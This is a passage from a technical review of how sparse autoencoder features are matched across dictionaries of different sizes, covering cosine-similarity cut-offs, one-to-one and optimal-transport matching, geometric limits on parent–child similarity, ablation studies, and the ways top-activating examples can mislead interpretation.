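The simplest way to turn a table of similarities into a list of matches is to pair each feature in the larger dictionary with its nearest neighbour, the most similar feature in the smaller one. This allows several children to have the same parent, whereas searching in the other direction would give each parent only one child.

Bussmann and Leask used this method on SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small. The SAEs ranged from 768 to about 98,000 features, and they studied the two smallest, with 768 and 1,536 features, in most detail. For each feature in the 1,536-feature SAE, they computed the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and those of all 768 features in the smaller SAE, and kept the highest value.

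One feature that fires on "with" had a match at a cosine similarity of 0.99, and that match also fires on "with" and promotes similar tokens. A feature for "make sure" had no close match. Its nearest neighbours were a feature for words like "suggest" and "report" (0.35), one for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and one for "protect" and "security" (0.30).

The 657 features whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or below were classed as novel. The other 879 were classed as similar, meaning either near-copies or refinements of features in the smaller dictionary. Each of the 1,536 features was then added to the smaller SAE, one at a time, and the change in reconstruction error was measured. If the smaller SAE already represents the feature's information, adding the feature should make the reconstruction overshoot and the error rise. If the information is new,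 the error should fall.

Nearly all the novel features lowered the error when added, while most of the similar ones raised it and about a third lowered it. Adding all 657 novel features together reduced the error by almost 10%. Decoder cosine, which is computed from the weights alone, therefore predicted fairly well how the SAE would behave on real data. This is good evidence that it measures whether two dictionaries contain the same information. It is weaker evidence about refinement, because a near-copy and a child can both raise the error.

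Bussmann and Leask nevertheless treated a feature in the larger dictionary as a child of every feature in the smaller one with which it had a cosine similarity above 0.7. They tested this by replacing parents with their children. Most replacements raised the error but reduced the number of features active at once. This fits the idea of splitting, in which narrower features represent roughly the same information with fewer active at a time. In a discussion of the post, one of them described a weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary that splits into features for individual days in the dictionary of about 49,000. The weekday feature's direction seemed close to the average of the directions for the days.

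They also compared decoder cosine with the masked cosine from the 2023 paper and found a high correlation for similar features. This is useful because masked cosine requires running the model on a large sample of text and recording when features fire, while decoder cosine requires only the weights. But they give no figure for the correlation, and the result applies only to similar features, not to children whose decoder directions are very different from the parent's.

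The authors describe the cut-off of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. It is near the point where most features switch from lowering the error to raising it, and also near 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* provides a chance baseline for such scores. It compares a dictionary of 1,024 features with one of 8,192, both for a layer with 128 neurons. The best matches clustered around cosines of 1 and 0.3. Random vectors gave almost the same distribution as the lower cluster, so a best match of 0.3 in that layer is no evidence that two features are related.

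This baseline depends on the number of entries in each vector and the size of the dictionary. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, and the best match for a random direction among 768 others would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.11. The neighbours of the "make sure" feature, at 0.30 to 0.35, are therefore much closer than random directions would be, though well below 0.7. A researcher who wants a generous shortlist could reasonably use a lower cut-off in GPT-2 than in the smaller layer.

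A cut-off chosen for one similarity measure doesn't transfer to another. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared small SAEs trained from different random starting points, about 1% of features had a match of at least 0.7 by decoder cosine, but about 30% did by activation cosine.

O'Neill and colleagues also used decoder cosine similarity to match features across three dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 9,216, by finding each larger-dictionary feature's nearest neighbour. Some features barely changed, such as one for O-type stars (very hot, bright stars), which had cosine similarities above 0.98 between all three sizes. Another feature, for periodicity in astronomical data, was present at every size, and the larger dictionaries added narrower versions of it, including one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a kind of active galaxy). The blazar feature was very dissimilar from the other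 refinements, so a strict cut-off might have excluded it.

O'Neill and colleagues' results also show why nearest neighbours need checking. A feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star, was the nearest match for features about Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models and Lyman break galaxies. They suggest that the only connection may be that the abbreviations LBV, LTB and LBG look alike. A nearest-neighbour search always returns a feature, even if the smaller dictionary contains no suitable parent.

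When O'Neill and colleagues matched the smallest dictionary to the largest through the middle one, they often got a different set of features than when they matched the two directly. Some sets agreed perfectly, but most of those had three features or fewer. For the rest, the overlap generally ranged from 0 to 60%. They changed the number of active features along with the dictionary size, so feature splitting may not be the only cause of these differences.

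Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, has a panel on its feature pages headed "Top Features by Cosine Similarity", so researchers don't have to calculate neighbours themselves. The page for one feature of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, from a dictionary of about 131,000, shows this panel alongside an automatic explanation ("instances of the word 'split' in various forms and contexts") and the tokens the feature promotes. A researcher looking for related features can start from the list and read their examples, without guessing which prompts would activate them.

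### One-to-one and shared matches

Many studies compare two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points. The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers often match features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This suits testing whether two dictionaries contain the same features, because each feature should then have exactly one counterpart.

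For that purpose, the details of the matching may not matter much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour search and the Hungarian algorithm gave sets of matched features that overlapped by 98%, although nearest-neighbour search takes much less computation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that matching by decoder cosine and matching by average activation on 50,000 images ranked several training methods for an image model in the same order. The paper's main results use decoder matching because it required no images.

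One-to-one matching doesn't suit refinement, because a parent should have several partners. The base64 feature in the 512-feature dictionary has three children in the 4,096-feature one, but the Hungarian algorithm can match it with only one of them. That child might not even be the closest, since the algorithm maximises the total similarity over all pairs. At least 3,584 features in the larger dictionary would have no partner at all. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAEs for language models before and after some of their weights are removed, uses a similar rule as its main measure, matching two features only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. The researchers chose this rule because it is conservative, but it also allows a parent only one child.

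Suvorikova and colleagues proposed a method in November 2026 that allows a parent to be shared among several children. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each feature receives a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. A plan $P$ then says how much weight to move from each feature $j$ in one dictionary to each feature $k$ in the other. It must use up all the weight in the first dictionary and deliver exactly the right amount to every feature in the second. Among the plans that do this, the method chooses the one that minimises

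$$\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\,c_{jk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b),\qquad c_{jk}=2(1-s_{jk})$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the activation cosine, so moving weight between similar features has a low transport cost. The lists $a$ and $b$ contain the two dictionaries' weights. The second term favours plans that spread each feature's weight over many partners, and the researcher controls that term's influence with $\varepsilon$.

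Suppose the first child fires on 10 of the parent's 1,000 tokens and a second child fires on the other 990. If these are the only three features, the plan sends 1% of the parent's weight to the small child and 99% to the large one, so the percentages show how much of the parent each child covers. All of each child's weight also comes from the parent, which identifies both as refinements.

However, this result follows from the accounting alone, since the parent's weight can't go anywhere else. In a full dictionary, it could go to other features. Because the method uses the unmasked activation cosine, the cost of moving weight from the parent to the small child is 1.8, barely less than the 2 for features that never fire together, so a rare child could easily receive some of its weight from unrelated features.

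In one experiment by Suvorikova and colleagues, two features from different SAEs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. The plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity would give the pair a single score and hide this difference. One would expect this imbalance if the first feature covered only part of what the second does, but they caution that the fractions do not establish that two features mean the same thing.

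The plan also depends considerably on $\varepsilon$. When a dictionary is compared with itself, a plan that matches every feature to its own copy keeps 100% of the weight on those copies. At $\varepsilon=0.10$, the actual figure was nearly 100% for the smallest model tested and about 80% for GPT-2, but under 30% for Pythia-160M. All the comparisons of trained SAEs also used two dictionaries of the same size, so the method has not yet been tested on a larger trained dictionary that splits the features of a smaller one.

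## Do refined features lie close to the feature they refine?

Every search by decoder cosine relies on a child's decoder direction being close to its parent's. Bricken and colleagues plausibly argue that features with similar meanings should affect the model's predictions in similar ways, and so should push its neurons in similar directions. For example, a feature that fires on full stops should make the model more likely to predict a space followed by a capital letter, and full-stop features for different contexts would share part of that effect. In their two-dimensional map of decoder directions, the base64 features formed a tight cluster, as did many other families.

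The map is evidence that features with similar directions often have related meanings. It is much weaker evidence that related features usually have similar directions, because a family whose members pointed in different directions would be scattered across the map and nobody would recognise it as a family.

*C²R* cites a finding that split features keep a high cosine similarity with their parents. This is true almost by definition in any study that uses cosine similarity to choose the children, so a fair test has to choose them some other way. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT 2 layer 8 residual stream* did so for the days of the week. It selected the features that fired strongly on the names of the days and only then analysed their decoder directions. Bussmann and Leask, using the same GPT-2 dictionaries, described the broad weekday feature as close to the average of the features for single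 days. This does not show that the broad feature is close to any of the single-day features, because a feature can be exactly the average of its children and still be far from all of them.

### How close one direction can be to many

Suppose a parent has $n$ children with decoder directions $d_1,\dots,d_n$, each of length one, and every pair of children has the same cosine $r$. Let the parent's direction $p$ be their average, rescaled to length one. The squared length of the children's sum is

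$$\Big\|\sum_i d_i\Big\|^2=n+n(n-1)r$$

because each of the $n$ children contributes 1 and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $r$. The dot product of the sum with any one child is $1+(n-1)r$. Dividing this by the length of the sum gives the cosine between parent and child:

$$p\cdot d_k=\frac{1+(n-1)r}{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)r}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

As the number of children grows, this approaches $\sqrt r$. Each child can be treated as a shared part of length $s$ plus a part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. Two children then have a cosine of $s^2$. Averaging many children cancels their separate parts and leaves the shared part, which has a cosine of $s = \sqrt r$ with each child.

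| Number of children | Perpendicular ($r=0$) | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.25$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

If the features for the seven days of the week had perpendicular directions, each would have a cosine of only 0.38 with a weekday feature that was exactly their average, so a cut-off of 0.7 would reject all seven. To pass, the seven would need a cosine of about 0.40 with one another. A very large set of refined features would need about 0.49.

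No parent direction has a higher average cosine with the children than the direction of their average. For any direction $p$ of length one, the average cosine equals the dot product of $p$ with the children's unscaled average, which can't exceed the length of that average. That length is the square root in the formula above. So a parent that points somewhere else can be closer to a few of its children, but only by being further from others. When the children are perpendicular to each other, the squares of their cosines with the parent add up to at most 1, so at most two of the cosines can reach 0.7, and at most six can reach 0.4, wherever the parent points.

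An SAE can learn a parent that has a low cosine similarity with its child because many features usually reconstruct a token's vector together. In Bussmann and Leask's GPT-2 dictionaries, between 35 and 44 features were active on an average token. The parent can supply a small part of the vector while other features supply the rest, and in that case a low cosine adds little reconstruction error. A parent that is usually the only active feature should be fairly close to its child. If the model's vector points in the child's direction, the best possible reconstruction from the parent alone leaves a share $1-c^2$ of the squared length unexplained, where $c$ is the cosine between parent and child. At 0.38, that share is 86%, and training would not favor a feature that reconstructs so badly.

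### The " P" features again

The refined features probably point in quite different directions, which would explain the footnote about the letter P, though Bricken and colleagues don't give this explanation. In their SAEs, a decoder direction lists a feature's effect on each of the layer's neurons, and the " P" features affect the neurons differently in different contexts.

Suppose 20 refined features had a cosine of 0.1 between each pair. A broad feature that averaged them would have a cosine of 0.38 with each, so ranking a larger dictionary by cosine similarity to the broad feature might place few of them near the top. A person reading the features that fire on " P" would find them regardless of their directions. The base64 features, by contrast, have similar directions.

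This explanation works only if the footnote refers to decoder cosine. Low decoder cosines would not have lowered the masked cosine, which compares activations. The broad feature seems to fire on every " P". If it does so at a steady strength, its masked cosine with a child is at least

$$\frac{\text{mean of the child's activations}}{\text{root mean square of the child's activations}}$$

with both taken over the tokens on which the child fires. This is 0.87 if the child's activations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and 0.71 if they follow an exponential distribution, with many weak activations and a few strong ones. Both are far above the cut-off of 0.4. The masked cosine should therefore have linked most of the family to the broad feature, unless the broad feature's strength varied a great deal between contexts. If the masked cosine is what they meant, it is more likely that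 somebody simply noticed the features while browsing. Computing both cosines for the family would settle the matter.

### Words that begin with "a"

Peng and colleagues published a much better test case in October 2026, although they were studying a different question. In their SAEs for Google's text-embedding model gemini-embedding-2, they looked for features that fire on words starting with a particular prefix, such as "a" or "ap". For each prefix and dictionary, they chose the feature and activation threshold that best separated words with that prefix from other words. They then measured recall, the share of held-out words with the prefix that activate the feature. They didn't use decoder directions to choose the features, so the test isn't circular.

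To describe the directions, they used their largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, as a reference. They took the direction of its best feature for each of 23 prefixes beginning with "a", then found the weighted sum of these directions closest to each feature in the smaller dictionaries.

| Dictionary size | What the feature fires on | Main weights on the reference directions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
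| 512 | Words in "a" | 0.91 "a", 0.11 "as", 0.08 "ab", 0.03 "ap", 0.02 "ah" | 88–100% on the four two-letter prefixes |
| 2,048 | Words in "ab" | 0.85 "ab", 0.36 "a" | 87% |
| 2,048 | Words in "ap" | 0.84 "ap", 0.34 "a" | 89% |
| 2,048 | Words in "as" | 0.79 "as", 0.36 "a" | 78% |

The "ap" feature is a clear refinement of the broad "a" feature. It fires on 89% of the held-out words in "ap" and on almost none of those in "ab", "ah" or "as". The broad feature fires on 88% of the words in "ap", so even if the two features miss entirely different words, it must fire on at least 86% of the "ap" words that activate the narrow one. Yet only a modest share of the narrow feature's direction lies along the "a" direction.

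The weights allow an estimate of the cosine between the two features:

$$0.34\times0.91+0.84\times0.03\approx0.33$$

This estimate assumes that the reference directions are perpendicular and that every decoder direction has length one. It also ignores the weights that Peng and colleagues left out of their table, which are the negative ones, the very small ones and those for the other 18 prefixes. The listed weights account for 82% of the squared length of the "ap" direction and 85% of the parent's. If the reference directions are perpendicular, the omitted weights could therefore change the estimate by at most 0.17 either way, giving a range of 0.17 to 0.50.

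It is reasonable, though not certain, to assume that the reference directions are perpendicular, since the median cosine between them is 0.008. But that median covers 231 pairs, and the estimate depends mainly on the pair "a" and "ap". If their cosine were 0.1, the estimate would rise to about 0.41. For the estimate to reach 0.7, their cosine would have to be about 0.48, and the two listed parts alone would then make the "ap" direction longer than one. A decoder cosine above 0.7 is therefore very unlikely.

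The same calculation gives 0.40 for "ab" and 0.41 for "as", so a cut-off of 0.7 would miss all three. The figures also agree with the formula for averages. Each child contains about 0.35 of the parent's direction, so two children should have a cosine of about 0.12 with each other, and 0.35 is the square root of 0.12.

In larger dictionaries the children lie further from the broad feature. The "ap" feature in the largest one still fires on 80% of the held-out words in "ap", but its direction has a weight of only 0.03 in the broad feature from the smallest dictionary, so on the same assumptions their cosine is close to zero. The median cosine between "a"-prefix features was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 and 0.008 in the largest. If the average cosines are near these medians, no single direction could have an average cosine above about 0.43 with the 22 distinct features in the dictionary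 of 32,768, or above about 0.23 with those in the largest. Some of this drop may not come from dictionary size, since Peng and colleagues also raised the number of features allowed to fire on a text from 64 to 128.

Why would a perfectly good child have so little of its parent's direction? When both can fire on the same text, the parent can supply the shared part, and the child only has to add the difference. Peng and colleagues use an identity that shows how much freedom this leaves. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the directions of the parent and child, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ their activations. For any number $\lambda$,

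$$z_i a_i+z_j a_j=(z_i+\lambda z_j)\,a_i+z_j\,(a_j-\lambda a_i)$$

The two sides are the same vector, and the features fire on the same texts on both sides if the parent's new activation stays above zero. But the child's direction changes from $a_j$ to $a_j-\lambda a_i$. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are perpendicular, the cosine between parent and child is $-\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. It is 0 when $\lambda=0$, $-0.71$ when $\lambda=1$, and 0.71 when $\lambda=-1$, which is possible if the parent always fires more strongly than the child. So neither the reconstruction nor the texts on which the features fire determine how close the parent and child are.

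How an SAE enforces sparsity can determine whether a refined feature lies close to its parent. A penalty on total activation favours a child that points partly towards its parent, because the parent can then activate less. In the extreme case, called feature absorption, the parent stops activating on the child's examples. A limit on the number of active features doesn't favour such a child as long as both features still activate. Peng and colleagues used a limit, whereas Bricken and colleagues used a penalty, as did Bussmann and Leask. Cosines between parents and children may therefore be higher in these older SAEs than in the letter-prefix example. That example also covers only one family of features in one embedding model, and spelling may be unusual. It refutes the claim that refined features always lie close to their parents, but it doesn't establish how often they don't.

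### When directions and activations disagree

The letter-prefix features have different directions and overlapping activations. Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two short examples that the two measures can disagree completely.

In one example, all the model's vectors point in the same direction $g$ and differ only in their length $z$. One feature fires when $z$ is at most 2, and another fires when $z$ is greater than 2. Both have decoder direction $g$ and activation $z$ when they fire, so whichever one fires reconstructs the vector exactly. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their activation cosine is 0 because they never fire together.

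In the reverse case, every vector has the form $z(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One feature adds $z\,g_1$ and the other adds $z\,g_2$. They always fire together at the same strength, so their activation cosine is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

Both examples are possible, but they are not equally likely in a trained SAE. Zhang and Wang's argument about duplicate features implies that training should merge the second pair and be much less likely to merge the first. Features that have nearly the same direction but fire on different tokens are therefore the more realistic problem, and Zhang and Wang's "the" and "whose" features are a mild example. Siblings can easily look like this, as can a parent and child after absorption.

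A high decoder cosine doesn't guarantee similar effects on the output either. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two directions, $u+\epsilon v$ and $u-\epsilon v$, that share a large part $u$ and differ only in the sign of a small part $\epsilon v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. With $\epsilon=0.1$, their cosine is 0.98. If the later layers respond only to $v$, the two features push the model's output in opposite directions. The construction doesn't show how often later layers in real models are insensitive to the larger part of a direction.

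In their idealised split, every child has the parent's decoder direction and only the plain activation cosine fails, which is the opposite of what happens with the letter prefixes. Each of $n$ equal children has an activation cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with the parent, so a cut-off of 0.7 finds the children when there are two (0.71) but not three (0.58), and a cut-off of 0.4 finds them when there are six (0.41) but not seven (0.38).

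These numbers are the same as for perpendicular decoder directions because two lists of activations that never overlap are also perpendicular vectors, and the parent's list is their sum. Even when the children are unequal, a child needs 49% of the parent's total squared activation to reach a cosine similarity of 0.7, and 16% to reach 0.4. A split of this kind can therefore have at most two children above 0.7 and six above 0.4. Masking solves this problem for activations, but it can't be used on decoder directions because they have no tokens to mask.

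### Unrelated features that score well

Lower cut-offs would find more of the missing children, but cosine searches already return features that don't belong. Bussmann and Leask added each feature of the larger GPT-2 dictionary to the smaller SAE. Of the 879 features above their cosine cut-off of 0.7, 281 lowered the reconstruction error, so they added something new. Of the 657 below it, 29 raised the error. The cut-off and the reconstruction test therefore classified 310 of the 1,536 features differently, or about 20%.

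These counts measure errors about new information, and the 281 cases may include true children, because a true child can add detail that its parent lacks. Suppose the model's vector is $f\,d$, where $d$ is the child's direction, and only a parent at cosine $c$ to $d$ responds in the smaller SAE. The parent's best reconstruction leaves a squared error of $f^2(1-c^2)$. Adding the whole child overshoots and leaves $f^2c^2$. Adding the child therefore reduces the error when $c$ is below 0.707 and increases it when $c$ is above 0.707.

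In this simple case, the turning point near 0.7 comes from the test itself. A child feature with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to its parent would lower the error and count as novel even if it fired only where its parent fired. Bussmann and Leask's cut-off is sensible for choosing which features to add to an SAE, which was their purpose, but it's a poor way to identify refinements.

Bussmann and Leask's "make sure" feature shows the risk of accepting much lower cosine similarities. Its three nearest neighbours have cosines of 0.30 to 0.35, but none is a broader version of "make sure". The closest is the feature for words like "suggest". Bussmann and Leask also checked that the smaller SAE lacked the concept. On tokens where the "make sure" feature fires, error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

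The "ap" feature's estimated cosine with its true parent is 0.33, in the same range as the cosines for these unrelated neighbours. "Ap" comes from the embedding model, whose vectors have 3,072 entries to GPT-2's 768, so a cosine of 0.33 is less likely to arise by chance there. Still, lowering the cut-off in GPT-2 to 0.3 to catch children like "ap" would also make "suggest" count as a parent of "make sure".

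Activation data can recover many of the same children without lowering the decoder cut-off. A search for features that fire mostly where the broad "a" feature fires would easily find the "ap" feature, because the "a" feature also fires on at least 86% of the "ap" feature's words in "ap". The masked cosine would probably find it too. But overlap also produces false matches. As with the broad " P" feature, any feature that fires at a steady strength on nearly every token gets a high masked cosine with almost everything, including unrelated features.

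Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, examined a feature that fires on about 20% of tokens and has no meaning they could identify. Its decoder direction is close to the direction in which the model's vectors vary most. Most of the interpretable features they checked fired only where this one fired, so by coverage it was their parent.

Coverage can also assign the wrong children to rarer parents. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the weekdays. Coverage gave it two children that respond to more specific references to time and a third that responds to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fired on those political words, but only weakly. Masked cosine might not catch this error, because cosine does not depend on overall strength. A parent that fires at a steady 0.1 on the child's tokens gets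 the same score as one that fires at a steady 10.

Researchers can add conditions to remove some of these matches. When Peng and colleagues searched their largest dictionary for parents and children, they required the parent to fire on at least 70% of the child's texts, with an allowance for sampling error, and the child to fire on no more than half of the parent's. They also required the parent to fire at least five times as often on the child's texts as on texts in general. A feature that fires on more than 20% of all texts cannot meet this condition, because it would have to fire on more than 100% of the child's texts. A feature like the one in *Tree SAE* would be right at the 20% limit, and a rare parent like the time feature could pass easily.

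This search returned 114,762 pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Peng and colleagues read the texts to choose which branches to show, so we can't tell from the sensible examples how many of the pairs are wrong.

Cao and colleagues propose a test that brings directions back in without comparing the parent's direction to the child's. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all others. The probe's weights give a direction $d^*$ for the child's concept in the model itself. The score is the smaller of two cosines:

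$$\min\big(d^*\cdot d_{\text{child}},\;d^*\cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big)$$

The political feature scored much lower than the two time features, as it should. This test may also underrate children like "ap" less than decoder cosine does. If the model's vectors for "ap" words contained equal amounts of perpendicular "a" and "ap" directions, and the probe recovered their sum, the probe's cosine with each feature would be 0.71, while the cosine between the two features would be 0. But the probe might not recover the sum, because it also has to distinguish "ap" words from other "a" words, which would push it away from the shared "a" direction. The method also needs a separate probe for each candidate child, so it is better suited to checking a shortlist than to searching a whole dictionary.

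### Comparisons with ablation

Two studies from 2026 compare cosine similarity with the effects of removing a feature. Neither tests refinement directly, but both provide evidence on how well geometry predicts behaviour.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* is about how features in one layer of a model give rise to features in the next. Droste and colleagues looked for triples of features in Pythia-160M in which a feature present after layer 7 and a feature in layer 8's update together predict a feature after layer 8. They removed the update feature's contribution wherever the first two features were both active and measured the change in the third. They called the effect strong if the change was at least two standard deviations of the third feature's activation.

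Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had strong effects. In 88% of these, neither of the two earlier features had a decoder cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the feature they helped to produce. A cosine search with a cut-off of 0.4 would still miss 62%. In a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, the corresponding figures were 54% at 0.7 and 19% at 0.4, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model.

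These numbers are not miss rates for refined features, because a cause doesn't have to resemble its effect. The study does show that several features can combine into a vector that none of them resembles. A parent and child feature that fire on the same token combine in a similar way.

Among triples in which the update feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the feature it affected, 70% had strong effects, compared with 15% of all candidates. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 increased the number of strong effects found from 2,254 to 3,876, while the share of matches that were strong fell only to 66%. The lower cut-off was the better choice in this setting, but it still found only about a tenth of all the strong effects.

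Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a tiny artificial network whose correct features are known. The network compressed 32 features into 8 numbers and kept 22 of the features. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed data and matched each of the 22 known features to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a recovery. Bal then presented each known feature alone, removed the matched SAE feature and measured the effect on the output.

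In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired when the known feature was present, so removing them did nothing. Bal's abstract reports this as 77% of the features that passed the cosine threshold of 0.90, but the 17 include matches below that threshold. The fairer figures come from a more carefully controlled rerun, where this happened to 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. The two in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999.

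Those near-perfect matches failed because the network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same axis, and the SAE used a single feature for both, which could fire for only one of them. The match with the other looked perfect because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, which was about −1. Bussmann and Leask's search keeps the sign and would have rejected these matches, so the audit's most alarming result doesn't apply to ordinary searches for refined features.

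Bal's more relevant measurements compare cosine similarity with how selectively ablation affected the intended output, among the matched features that did fire. The correlation, with selectivity on a logarithmic scale, was 0.86 in the good SAE (21 features) and 0.47 in the poor one (18 features). The samples are small, but they suggest that cosine similarity is a better guide in a good SAE than in a poor one, which would make it less reliable for judging whether an SAE is good.

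Bal also tried the method on a public GPT-2 SAE, using 83 concepts with eight matching and eight non-matching prompts for each. Only seven concepts had a match at a cosine of 0.5 or more, and one of those seven matched features never fired on its concept. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cause might be the SAE, or it might be that each concept's direction was estimated roughly from a few prompts, since a set of prompts built from a template produced more of these shared matches. In a search for refined features, a feature like this would appear to have unrelated features as its refinements. A researcher can look for such features before reading any examples by counting how many other features have the same nearest neighbour.

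## Do the strongest examples show what a feature responds to?

Cosine searches return unrelated features along with real refinements, so someone still has to read examples of the text that activates each feature. People usually start with the top-activating examples, the passages on which a feature fires most strongly. These can mislead even a careful reader, and some of the same problems affect similarity measures. Templeton and colleagues mostly show top-activating examples for the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and interpret them as the most extreme cases of what a feature represents. If that is right, twenty passages may be enough to tell a refined feature from its siblings.

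### Strong and weak activations

The strongest examples are a fairly good guide to the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so a name based on the top examples would fit most of those tokens. The share falls from 98% at the strongest activations to 25% at the weakest, but even 25% is nearly 200 times the share in the training data, so weak activations are still evidence of Arabic.

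The Golden Gate Bridge feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary is a harder case. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of its activations from 0 (the text is unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments, and ratings fell as activations weakened.

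*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by an outside researcher who had also worked on SAEs, points out that, by these ratings, the median text on which the feature fires is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimates from the published graph that the feature's name fits fewer than 10% of its activations, and compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid".

Templeton and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and are highly specific. In a one-layer model, the claim about effect follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive argument for larger models, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues studied, is much larger.

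The reply is convincing for any single token, but weak activations can far outnumber strong ones. Suppose a tenth of a feature's activations have strength 10 and the rest have strength 1. The strong ones then make up 92% of the total squared activation but only 53% of the total activation. One commenter on the critique suggested judging a name by its share of the total activation instead of its share of the tokens. Bricken and colleagues did something similar for the Arabic feature and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text. Nobody in these exchanges has published the equivalent figure for the bridge feature, which would be a fairer test of the name than the median.

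Templeton and colleagues also observed that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific with little increase in reconstruction error. This is better evidence that the weak activations don't matter much, though the researchers give no numbers.

Weak activations can hide the relationship between a refined feature and a broader one. The bridge feature's strong activations make it a plausible child of a broader San Francisco feature, but a coverage test that counts every token equally could reject it, because most of the tokens on which it fires may have nothing to do with San Francisco. Activation cosine is less affected than a simple count because it gives more weight to tokens with stronger activations. In the example above, the tenth of tokens with strong activations would contribute 92% of the feature's squared length. Activation cosine is probably also more reliable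 here than a reader who looks at a random sample of activations and concludes that the feature has no meaning.

### The text that supplies the examples

A feature's top examples also depend on which text the researcher searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can badly mislead people. They studied BERT, an early Google language model, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. They randomly selected neurons in the last layer and, for each neuron, read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly.

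Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection, so anyone who searched only one would have confidently reached the wrong conclusion. On Quora, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described events such as a wartime air battle. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents or other objects out of bags and pockets.

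This was typical, as the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. So a consistent set of top examples did not even show that the neuron was a better unit of analysis than a random mixture.

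Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from different collections lie in different regions of its vector space, with similar sentences close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one neighbourhood, so they resemble each other even if the direction is meaningless. In another collection, the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood and share something else. Differences in activation strength explain only part of this variation between collections, because the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of comparisons.

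SAE features should be less prone to this version of the illusion. A neuron or a random direction has some value on every sentence, so there is always a top ten. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so a researcher who searches unsuitable text may find no examples and at least notice the problem. Some features also respond to the same thing in very different data. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text. It was also the most active feature, on average, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they tried.

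The choice of text can still hide part of what an SAE feature does. Templeton and colleagues took their examples from two public datasets, which contain none of the user-assistant conversations that Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model. One feature fires in those datasets on speaker labels in scripts and interviews, such as "Host" and "Secretary", but it also fires reliably on prompts in the assistant's chat format. When the researchers set the feature to a large negative value, the model stopped describing itself as an AI and answered that it was a person. The dataset examples alone would suggest that the feature represents the layout of dialogue, and someone who read only those would miss the role that Templeton and colleagues think it plays in how the model represents itself as an assistant.

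Searching a more varied collection helps somewhat. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons, argues that its results are less exposed to the illusion because its examples come from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. Each set of top examples came from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

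This check is less useful for refined features, because a good refinement should often fire on only one kind of text. For example, the top twenty examples of the feature for "the" in machine-learning papers would look the same if it also fired in another field, but slightly too weakly for those examples to make the list.

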